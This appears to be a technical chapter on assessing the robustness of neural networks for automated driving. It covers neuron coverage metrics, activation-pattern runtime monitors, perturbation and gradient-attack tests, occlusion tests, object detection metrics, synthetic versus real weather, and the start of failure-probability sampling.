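neuron k-activation = occupied cells / (C(c,k) × 2^k)

C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons from c, and each choice has 2^k on-off combinations. Suppose a layer has three neurons and two images produce the patterns 110 and 011, where 1 means on. The three pairs of neurons have four combinations each, which makes 12 cells. Each image fills three cells and the two images have no cells in common, so the pair coverage is 6/12. For k = 1, the metric resembles neuron coverage but also requires each neuron to be off at least once.

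A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and therefore 130,560 cells. It has 2,763,520 triples, which give 22,108,160 cells. A computer can handle these numbers, unlike the 2^256 combinations of the whole layer.

Two properties of the formula make its results look better or worse than they are. Any single image puts each pair of neurons into one of four states and each triple into one of eight, so coverage starts at 25% of the cells for pairs and 12.5% for triples. In principle, twelve patterns can fill all 130,560 pair cells. The construction is the same as for the nine images that cover 40 yes-or-no categories, except that each neuron is on in six of eleven patterns, and there are 462 ways to choose those six.

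Real images do not allow such free choice, so some cells may be impossible to fill. If two neurons respond to features that never occur together, no image can switch both on. A neuron that is always off makes 510 pair cells unreachable. Experts can exclude sunny nights from a table of operating conditions, but they do not know which combinations of neurons to exclude. A result of 80% may therefore mean that a fifth of the situations are missing from the data, or that the data already covers every combination the network can produce.

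### The activation pattern metric

A second metric by Cheng and colleagues looks for images that affect the network unusually. They reason that images from the same scenario class should switch on similar numbers of neurons. To calculate the metric, an engineer:

1. collects images from one scenario class and chooses a layer near the output;
2. counts the active neurons in that layer for each image;
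3. divides the range of possible counts into equal groups and sorts the images into them;
4. finds the largest group and sets it aside together with its two neighbours;
5. divides the number of remaining images by the total.

Suppose 100 images of dry motorways by day are grouped for a layer of 256 neurons. The eight groups, each 32 neurons wide, contain 0, 2, 10, 60, 20, 5, 3 and 0 images. The fourth group is the largest. It and its two neighbours contain 10 + 60 + 20 = 90 images, so the deviating share is 10%.

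The number of groups affects the result. If the engineer merges the same data into four groups of 2, 70, 25 and 3 images, only the last group lies outside the majority group and its neighbours, and the deviating share drops to 3%. An acceptance criterion based on this metric would have to fix the number of groups as well as the layer.

A high value may mean that the scenario class is too broad, for example including both empty roads and traffic jams. It may also result from wrong labels, damaged images or a network that reacts erratically to small differences. Cheng and colleagues recommend examining the reasons, and the metric is most useful for choosing which images to inspect.

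A low value is harder to interpret because the metric counts active neurons without recording which ones. One image could activate the first 128 neurons of a layer and another the remaining 128, and both would fall into the same group despite sharing no active neurons. The metric also does not measure whether the network's answers are correct. If the network fails to detect the same pedestrian in all 100 images, the deviating share may well be zero.

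### Later coverage criteria

In 2018, Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a family of finer criteria that use a neuron's numerical output. K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs seen in training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and there are five sections, test outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 cover two of them. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 12, and strong activation coverage counts only those above the range. Two other criteria record which neurons are the most active in each layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that computes several of these criteria as well as neuron coverage and the neural version of MC/DC.

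Kim, Feldt and Yoo added a direct comparison with the training data. Their surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input's activations are, using either their estimated likelihood given the training data or their distance from the training activations. Surprise coverage measures how much of the range of surprise values a test set covers. Unlike neuron coverage, surprise adequacy gives a value for each input, so a team can use it to sort new images.

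Other researchers focused on the neurons that influence the network's answer. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, identify important components layer by layer and use them to assess how varied a test set is. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, trace the score for the chosen class backwards and keep the neurons that contribute most in each layer. These neurons form a path through the network. Coverage depends on how much the paths of the test inputs differ from those of the training data. Masking the neurons on such paths changed 98.9% of predictions on average, which is good evidence that the paths matter to the decision. The team also reports that its coverage distinguishes test sets of equal size that contain different numbers of natural errors.

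NLC, a layer-wise criterion that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, uses no thresholds. It measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, using the average absolute covariance within each layer. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that this is a poor measure of coverage because adding tests can lower it. In their example, two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

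Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent such drops by ignoring tests that lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, starting with ±10 gives 100 and starting with ±5 gives 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so its value does not indicate what share of the testing is complete. Two of these critics, Kim and Yoo, had devised a competing approach called surprise adequacy, but the arithmetic behind their objection is easy to check.

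### Does high coverage mean a robust network?

Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, where tests that execute more code are thought more likely to find faults. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from this analogy. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues point to research that found no strong link between code coverage and fault detection even in ordinary software, which weakens the analogy.

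*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest test of the idea. The team trained 25 networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They then attacked each network with three methods, added the successful attack images to the training data and retrained, which produced another 75 networks. For all 100 networks, they measured coverage on the original test images and compared it with two measures of robustness. One was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an attacker must change an image before the network's answer can change, so a higher score means a more robust network.

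They used Kendall's tau, which compares how two metrics rank the same networks. It is +1 if both metrics put every pair of networks in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, tau ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage had the lower robustness score in about 65% of pairs. Strong activation coverage was the only criterion with a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared only on CIFAR10. Changes in coverage after retraining didn't correlate with improvements in robustness, except for one negative correlation.

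These results are a strong reason not to cite high coverage as evidence that a network is robust. They are less informative about choosing tests, because the main comparison used the same test images on different networks, whereas an engineer usually compares different test sets on one network. The correlations also varied between types of network, and the study covered only attacks on small images.

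Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attack methods to also increase neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. Two of their eight networks predict the steering angle from a car's front camera. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Of the correlations between coverage and how natural the images looked, one was strong and positive and 44 were negative.

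The design partly explains this result. An attack that must increase coverage as well as cause errors has less freedom to cause errors, so some loss of success is expected. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

### Does coverage help to find faults?

Defenders of coverage can reply that its purpose is to guide the search for new tests, and that this search finds faults that other methods miss. The best support comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which repeated and extended an experiment from *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020). The 2022 study used four sets of images, including satellite photographs, to compare DeepHunter with two attacks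 that use the network's gradients. DeepHunter alters images by rotation, blurring, noise and similar changes, using coverage as a guide.

The gradient-based attacks caused significantly more errors (p < 0.001). But retraining networks on the attack images lowered their accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024), and networks retrained on DeepHunter's images remained vulnerable to the attacks. The benefits of retraining still did not transfer when the team restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two approaches find different defects.

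This shows that a team should not rely on gradient-based attacks alone, but it does not show that coverage guidance helps, because DeepHunter's alterations might find the same faults without it. Li, Ma and colleagues had raised a similar objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), attributing the faults found in such testing mainly to the search for adversarial images. To settle the question, researchers have to keep the alterations the same and compare the results with and without the coverage requirement.

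Yang and colleagues retrained networks with misclassified images that increased coverage, and separately with misclassified images that did not. None of the 11 quality measures differed significantly between the two groups, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The test could have missed a small benefit, but the result gives no reason to prefer images that increase coverage.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues made the same comparison on a task much closer to driving. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find people in crowded scenes. They then altered images from a separate set and kept those on which the detector's precision score fell to 60% or less of its original value, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. Some runs also required the altered image to increase coverage. Finally, they retrained the detector with the images they had kept. The table gives the average improvement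 over the original detector, in percent:

| Images used for retraining | Tested on | With coverage requirement | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | clean images | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Natural alterations | adversarial images | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Natural alterations | corrupted images | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial alterations | clean images | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial alterations | adversarial images | 63.5 | 67.2 |
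| Adversarial alterations | corrupted images | 35.9 | 36.4 |

Retraining helped, but the coverage requirement added no benefit. Each figure in the last column averages only two detectors, which is too few to conclude that coverage does harm. For natural alterations tested on adversarial images, those two scored 58.3 and 68.6, a gap three times the difference between the averages.

None of these studies evaluated neuron k-activation or the activation pattern metric, so the evidence against these two metrics is indirect. They might do better than neuron coverage because they use combinations of neurons or compare images within one scenario class, but this still needs to be demonstrated. Until then, a team can reasonably use them to pick images for inspection, but not as acceptance criteria for robustness. It also should not choose an image that raises coverage over one that exposes a dangerous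 error.

### Warning about unfamiliar patterns during driving

Activation patterns are also useful on the road, where the images have no labels and the vehicle therefore cannot check directly whether the network is right. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes checking whether the current pattern resembles one from training. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they store the on-off pattern of a layer near the output in a set for that class. During driving, when the network classifies an object as a car, a monitor looks for the current pattern in the set for cars and issues a warning if it is missing.

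A plain list of patterns would be long, and it would trigger a warning whenever a single neuron differed. Cheng and colleagues therefore use binary decision diagrams, which are graphs where each node stands for one neuron and has one branch for on and one for off. The branches eventually lead to "stored" or "not stored". Paths that continue in the same way share the rest of the graph, so a compact diagram can hold a very large number of patterns. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron.

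The diagram also makes it easy to add similar patterns. Suppose the only stored pattern is 001. Allowing the first neuron to take either value adds 101, and doing the same for the second and third adds 011 and 000. The set now contains every pattern within a Hamming distance of one, meaning at most one neuron differs from 001. Repeating the step allows two differences, and so on. In practice, the diagrams handle only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, engineers monitor the neurons with the greatest influence on the class and let the others take any value.

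The allowed distance determines how useful the warnings are. Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a network with 98.81% accuracy on MNIST. They report percentages, which correspond to the following counts for the standard 10,000 test images, 119 of which the network got wrong:

| Neurons allowed to differ | Warnings | Warnings on wrong answers | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
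| 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

The paper emphasises that warnings become more reliable as the allowed distance grows. The last column, which the paper does not report, shows that the monitor also misses more errors. With two differences allowed, it gives no warning for 100 of the 119 errors. At this setting's warning rate, a network that classifies one object 30 times per second would still trigger a warning about every six seconds, and about two thirds of the warnings would concern correct answers.

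For stop signs, the paper reports that 54.54% of the monitor's warnings were for misclassified images when three neurons could differ. All the percentages in this experiment are consistent with a set of 240 images. If that was the size of the set, the monitor gave 11 warnings, six of them for misclassified images. Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a system that selects the vehicle ahead on a motorway, but report no results.

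Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning always means the pattern is new, because the diagram contains every recorded pattern. The network's answer may still be right, however, and it can also be wrong when the pattern is familiar. The error rates come from images similar to the training data, whereas the monitor is most needed when conditions change. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could treat frequent warnings as a sign that conditions have changed and the network needs an update.

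Later designs record more than whether each neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to encode which of several ranges its output falls in, and allows for small perturbations when building the set of stored patterns. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also stores patterns from wrong answers, so a monitor can detect similarities to past errors. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), other researchers have achieved state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs using binary patterns without decision diagrams.

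Whichever design a team chooses, the vehicle needs a safe response to each warning. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest passing the warnings to the sensor fusion system, which combines information from several sensors and could then give the camera network's output less weight.

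## Testing robustness with altered images

Activation metrics show at most that an image is unusual for the network. A more direct way to measure robustness is to alter images with known labels and record how much the network's output worsens. In its simplest form, this test needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

### From a list of disturbances to a score

The ODD determines the list of disturbances. A car that drives in winter needs snow and low sun on the list, while a shuttle in an underground car park needs neither. Weather is only part of the list. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems, sorts 20 corruptions into weather, sensor and object levels. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to real footage from forward-facing car cameras. It also mentions glare, motion blur and compression artefacts among the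 problems these cameras have in practice.

If a vehicle combines several sensors, a simulated disturbance has to be consistent across them. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Simulated fog alters the camera image and removes lidar points depending on their distance, whereas simulated night affects only the camera.

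The next step is to fix the strength of each alteration, preferably in physical units. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) simulates rain on camera images at densities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20. These are settings in a graphics library, so they can't be looked up in weather records. Its fog parameter for lidar is 0.005, 0.02 or 0.06. If these values are attenuation coefficients per metre, as is usual in such simulations, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres, which an engineer can compare with the ODD.

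The team then applies every disturbance to a frozen, labelled test set and runs the network on the original and altered images. Cheng and colleagues condense the results into one number:

perturbation loss = (1/|In|) × Σ minᵢ [NN(Tᵢ(in, ε)) − NN(in)]

In is the test set, and NN(in) is the network's score for the correct answer on one image. Tᵢ is one of the listed perturbations, and ε is its strength. For each image, the formula takes the score change from the perturbation that lowers the score most, then averages these changes over all images. In the paper's example, the worst of three perturbations lowers the score for "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, so the value for this image is −0.22.

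With the negative sign, a network that loses 0.9 on every image passes an acceptance criterion that requires a perturbation loss of "at most 0.1", because −0.9 is less than 0.1. It is safer to reverse the sign and report the size of the drop, as the rest of this section does. The formula also uses the same ε for every perturbation, but a rotation in degrees and a noise level have no common scale, so each perturbation needs its own strength. Finally, if every perturbation raises the score for an image, that gain offsets losses on other images unless gains are counted as zero.

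A good average can also hide a severe failure. Suppose two networks each process ten images of pedestrians, and a score below 0.5 means that the car ignores the pedestrian:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on nine of the images | 0.10 each | 0.01 each |
| Drop on the tenth image | 0.10 (0.95 to 0.85) | 0.91 (0.96 to 0.05) |
| Average drop | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians ignored | 0 | 1 |

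The perturbation loss is the same for both networks, but only network B would make the car hit someone. A report should include both the largest drop and the number of images on which the answer changes, because a drop from 0.53 to 0.47 may change the answer even though a larger drop from 0.91 to 0.69 does not.

Results for each perturbation are also necessary, because the formula does not show which one caused the loss. nn-dependability-kit computes the average and maximum drop in confidence for each. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the toolbox alters an image of a German "end of no overtaking zone" sign in seven ways. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, lowers the network's confidence in the correct sign from 100% to 16.6% and changes its answer. But a large drop on one image is a poor guide to where a network needs work. Over the whole data set, Cheng and colleagues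 identify snow and a gradient attack as the main weaknesses. They call the network robust against haze and fog, where even the largest drop is close to zero.

### Attacks that use the network's gradient

Bad weather and attacks call for separate tests because a team can estimate how often it rains, but an attacker can choose the worst pattern at the worst moment. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes a joint workflow that uses two established analyses side by side. The hazard analysis of ISO 26262 rates how severe a failure is, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still react. The threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, rates the impact and feasibility of an attack.

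The 2018 formula allows natural disturbances, such as rotations, and gradient attacks in the same list. It keeps only the worst result for each image, so a strong attack will usually determine the value, which then doesn't measure the effect of weather. Computing the loss separately for natural disturbances and attacks avoids this.

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Software computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would increase or decrease the network's error. The attack then changes all pixels at once in the harmful direction:

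altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each pixel becomes up to 8 levels brighter or darker. People hardly notice such a change, but the small effects of several hundred thousand pixels add up.

FGSM takes a single step, so it relies on the gradient pointing in the right direction for the whole step. Suppose the score for the correct answer is 0.9 on the original image, falls to 0.2 at a change of 3 levels, and rises again to 0.8 at 8 levels. FGSM tests only the change of 8 levels and finds a drop of 0.1. An iterated attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the attack sets it back to the limit. In this example, PGD would find the drop of 0.7 at 3 levels. DeepFool, which Cheng and colleagues also mention, instead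 looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.

Attack suites combine several methods because each one misses some image changes that would fool the network. AutoAttack, a widely used suite, runs four attacks. Two are iterated gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful change, and one searches at random using only the network's outputs. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

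Random search is useful because gradient attacks can fail even on a network that isn't robust. If a developer multiplies the values of the last layer by 1,000 before the software converts them to probabilities, every answer stays the same, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the probabilities are now so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and the measured loss is zero. Developers can cause the same effect by accident, for instance with a preprocessing step that rounds pixel values.

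An assessor can catch many such errors with simple checks. When ε is 128, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it stays high, the attack isn't working. It is also a warning sign if random noise causes more errors than an attack of the same strength.

Testing a network with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness. If the network gets 60% of the images right under the strongest attack tried, its worst-case accuracy is at most 60%. The same limit applies to natural disturbances, where good results at three fog densities do not rule out a failure at a density in between. A certified bound gives a lower limit on robustness, and random sampling with confidence limits can estimate how often disturbed inputs cause errors. Because FGSM is a weak attack, the traffic-sign network's poor result against it is more informative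 than a good result would have been.

Pixel attacks are also only loosely related to what attackers can do on the road. Attackers rarely control the camera's data, but they can put up a sticker. Pavlitska and colleagues consider a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network mistake the vehicle for an empty road. They rate the risk as high because the sticker could cause a crash and the attacker only needs to get close to the vehicle. Testing for this threat requires optimising a patch that works from many distances and angles, so a network's resistance to small changes in every pixel does not show whether it would resist such a sticker.

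### Covering part of the object

Every ODD with other road users implies occlusion as a disturbance. The sliding-patch test by Cheng and colleagues measures occlusion sensitivity, which is the share of patch positions touching the object at which the patch pushes the score below the threshold. For an object detector, the score is the highest among all boxes that overlap substantially with the true box. The test requires images in which annotators have outlined each object exactly.

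In the pedestrian example, 5 of the 30 positions are hot, and all five are on the head. Their location can matter more than the ratio. If the same part is hot in many images, Cheng and colleagues recommend testing whether the network still detects the object when something real covers that part. For this network, the team should collect images of pedestrians whose heads are hidden, for example behind a traffic sign.

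The size of the patch strongly affects the result. Suppose a pedestrian fills a rectangle of 20 × 60 pixels, the head is 10 × 10 pixels, and the network fails only when the patch covers the whole head. If the patch moves one pixel at a time, the numbers are:

| Patch | Positions that touch the pedestrian | Hot positions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2,001 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 20 × 20 | 3,081 | 121 | 3.9% |
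| 30 × 30 | 4,361 | 441 | 10.1% |

The network is the same in every row, and a patch smaller than the head would give zero. A fixed patch also distorts comparisons between near and distant objects. For a pedestrian half as tall and half as wide, the 20 × 20 patch gives 256/1,421, or 18%, although the network's weakness is the same. Scaling the patch to 10 × 10 gives 36/741, or 4.9%, close to the original 3.9%. An acceptance criterion should therefore define the patch as a fraction of the object's size and fix its colour, the step width and the threshold.

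### Missed objects, displaced boxes and false alarms

The perturbation loss assumes that the network has one output per image. Cheng and colleagues remark that the formula is easy to extend to several outputs, but a detector returns a varying number of boxes, and it can be wrong in different ways. Missing a pedestrian can kill someone, drawing the box in the wrong place can make the car misjudge the pedestrian's path, and reporting a pedestrian who isn't there can cause needless braking, which is dangerous on a motorway.

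Evaluation software sorts these errors by comparing each detected box with the true ones. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). Many benchmarks accept a box of the right class if the IoU is at least 0.5. A box of the correct size can reach this value even when displaced sideways by a third of its width. For a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, that is 60 centimetres, which could place it in the wrong lane. A box with an IoU just below 0.5 counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the automated car would still have detected an object there.

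The usual summary score, mean average precision (mAP), combines the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) with its recall (the share of objects it finds) and averages the result over the classes.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) show why it matters to report precision and recall separately. They trained five detectors only on images of clear days and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. For people, the precision of the YOLO11m detector hardly changed between clear days and night, from 75% to 74%, but its recall fell from 55% to 36%, so it missed 64% of the people at night. For cars, the recall of Faster R-CNN, an older design, fell from 81% to 69%. Its precision fell further, from 48% to 18%, which means more than four false alarms for every correct detection.

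For each disturbance, the team can report the misses by class and distance, the position error of the accepted bounding boxes, and the false alarms per image. These values depend on the confidence threshold for accepting a detection. A lower threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the test has to use the same threshold as the vehicle.

### Results for cameras and lidar

Mahin and colleagues used an IoU limit of 0.5 and averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. The table shows mAP for three of their five detectors, where 1 is perfect:

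| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Night was by far the hardest condition for all the detectors. Mahin and colleagues also divide each detector's average in bad conditions by its clear-day value. Faster R-CNN scores highest on this index, at 0.80, and YOLO11m scores 0.75, although YOLO11m is better in every column. A relative measure can therefore favour a network with a lower clear-day value, so an assessor should always ask for the absolute values too.

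The drops are due to differences between data sets as well as weather. The clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, which shows different roads and traffic. Two detectors in the table improve in fog, which suggests that the ACDC images are easier in some other respect. The results for individual classes are also uncertain. YOLO11m's score for trucks falls by 91% at night, but the night images contain only 22 trucks.

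Comparing networks by metrics based on confidence scores, such as the perturbation loss, can be misleading. Mahin and colleagues also measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. On clear days, the gap was 0.02 for YOLO11m but 0.44 for DETR, so a drop of 0.2 in the score means something different for each network.

For 3D detection, the most common test is nuScenes-C, which adds simulated disturbances to nuScenes, a public set of camera and lidar recordings. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) lists the following mAP values in percent, averaged over five strengths:

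| Disturbance | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 67.6 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 67.2 |

Snow makes the camera network fail almost completely and fog is the most harmful weather for lidar, but the combined system loses less than three points in any of these conditions. Weather tests alone would miss the two worst cases for CenterPoint, whose score falls to 20.8 when the lidar loses part of its field of view and to 11.0 when the correction for the car's own movement is faulty.

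The same paper presents a new detector, RoboDistill, which scores 69.0 in snow. Its image network had already been trained on all 27 types of corruption in the benchmark, so this result shows how well the detector handles types of disturbance included in its training. An assessor should ask which disturbances the developers used in training, and withhold some from them for the final test.

An average over many corruptions can hide a complete failure on one of them. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector's score falls from 74.9 on clean data to an average of 68.5 over 20 corruptions. If the score on one of the 20 had been zero, the average would have been only about 3.4 points lower.

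Lidar segmentation assigns each measured point to a class such as road or vehicle. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) tested ten networks with eight corruptions at three strengths, including fog, wet ground, missing beams and interference from other lidars. All lost much of their accuracy. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). It divides the network's total error over the three strengths of each corruption by that of a reference network, and averages this ratio over the eight corruptions. A value of 100% means the network does as badly as the reference on average. Because mCE uses the error on corrupted data rather than the drop in accuracy from clean data, a network that is more accurate in all conditions gets a better value even if its accuracy drops just as much.

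Changes that reduce the computation a network needs can affect this score. *NUC-Net* (2025) reports that dividing the distance from the sensor into a quarter as many cells raised a common network's mCE from 103.3% to 115.8%. A team that simplifies its network for the car's computer therefore has to repeat the robustness test.

Abou Haidar and colleagues also show that a network with a high average score over all classes can still score poorly on one of them, even without disturbances. FRNet had the best overall score of all the networks on one data set, at 66.0%. But when they merged pedestrians and cyclists into one class of living beings, FRNet scored only 55.6% on that class, while an older network reached 83.5%.

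### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Most of these benchmarks rely on simulated disturbances, because real bad weather is rare, unpredictable and expensive to label. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well they stand in for the real thing. They took segmentation networks trained on clear street scenes and measured each one on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real images from ACDC. They then computed the correlation between the two scores across the networks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

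| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks and that researchers need not collect images of real bad weather. This conclusion is too strong for automated vehicles. The correlation for fog is 0.35, which means that differences in results on synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in results on real fog. The traffic-sign network's good fog result is therefore weak evidence that it would perform well in real fog. The low correlation for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

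Even a high correlation supports only comparisons between networks. If every network lost twice as much performance in real snow as in synthetic snow, the correlation would be the same, but a team relying on the synthetic result would predict only half the real loss. Agnihotri and colleagues also used the middle of five strengths because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong for the task. This is sensible for distinguishing between networks, but it doesn't show what real amount of snow the chosen strength corresponds to.

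Simple fog filters do badly because they ignore how far away objects are. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that corruption benchmarks treat fog as an image transformation, while physically based simulations compute it from the depth of the scene. In the standard model, contrast falls exponentially with distance. At a visibility of 150 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps about 67% of its contrast, but one 100 metres away keeps only 14%. A filter that treats both alike can remove too much contrast from near objects and too little from distant ones.

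Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared actual scores. They recorded about 700 kilometres of driving in and around Beijing in winter, trained detectors on clear scenes, and tested them on real and simulated bad weather. The table shows the average precision for cars in percent. The ranges cover different simulation tools, leaving out one that apparently did not alter the camera images:

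| Sensor and condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |

Because the real and simulated images show different scenes, the simulations may only appear far too mild for cameras in fog and too harsh for lidar in snow. For lidar, the value 33.2 recurs under several unrelated disturbances, so it is probably the score on unaltered data. If so, the detector did better in real snow than on undisturbed scans, which means the snowy scenes must have been easier. The camera result is more worrying, because the system seemed to work in simulated fog but scored close to zero in real fog, though different scenes may explain part of that gap. Recording the same route in clear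 and bad weather would separate the effect of the weather from that of the scene.

Spraying real water on a test track avoids some of these problems but adds others. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from a German test site where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres of rain per hour produced only 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. In another experiment they cite, the lidar received fewer points from its target as the rain increased, but more again at the highest setting, probably because the operators had changed the nozzles, which changed the drops. Xia and colleagues measured their own artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that it varied even within that area. They propose rating each path through the rain by the natural rainfall it resembles, such as 11.5 millimetres per hour for one of their best paths.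 A test report should at least state the rainfall measured where the sensor was.

Developers can also adjust simulations to real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, uses a strength of synthetic rain or snow only if selected image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images. The paper cautions that this checks appearance and does not show that robustness rankings carry over. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated driving data set with three calibrated fog densities, similarly recommends validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

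Synthetic disturbances therefore work well for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new version of the network is worse than the last. To claim that the network's performance drops by no more than a stated amount in fog, a team needs labelled images of real fog from its own ODD and its own sensors. Even a few hundred images would be enough to check whether the drop measured in simulated fog is roughly right or several times too small.

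## Estimating the probability of failure by sampling

Tests with altered images measure how much a network's output worsens under each disturbance, but a safety argument usually also needs to know how often the network will fail. Any large perception network will miss a pedestrian under some disturbance, so the existence of such a disturbance doesn't distinguish good networks from bad ones. Standards for safety-critical systems limit the rate of dangerous failures. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes two common forms of these limits: failures per unit of time for systems that work continuously, such as flight control, and failures per demand for systems that act only when triggered, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The tolerable rate for a network depends on the rest of the vehicle, because another sensor may catch its errors.

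### One image and the whole operating profile

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the failure probability for a single image. An engineer first chooses a distribution of perturbations, and then a function s that is zero or higher exactly when the network fails. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. For a detector that ignores a pedestrian at a confidence of 0.5 or less, s can be 0.5 minus the confidence. The definition is then:

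failure probability = P(s(X) ≥ 0)

X is the image after a random perturbation. If the perturbation is random noise of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and the network misses the pedestrian in 3 of every 1,000 noisy copies on average, the failure probability is 0.003. Stronger noise would give a different value, so the probability is meaningful only when the noise distribution is specified.

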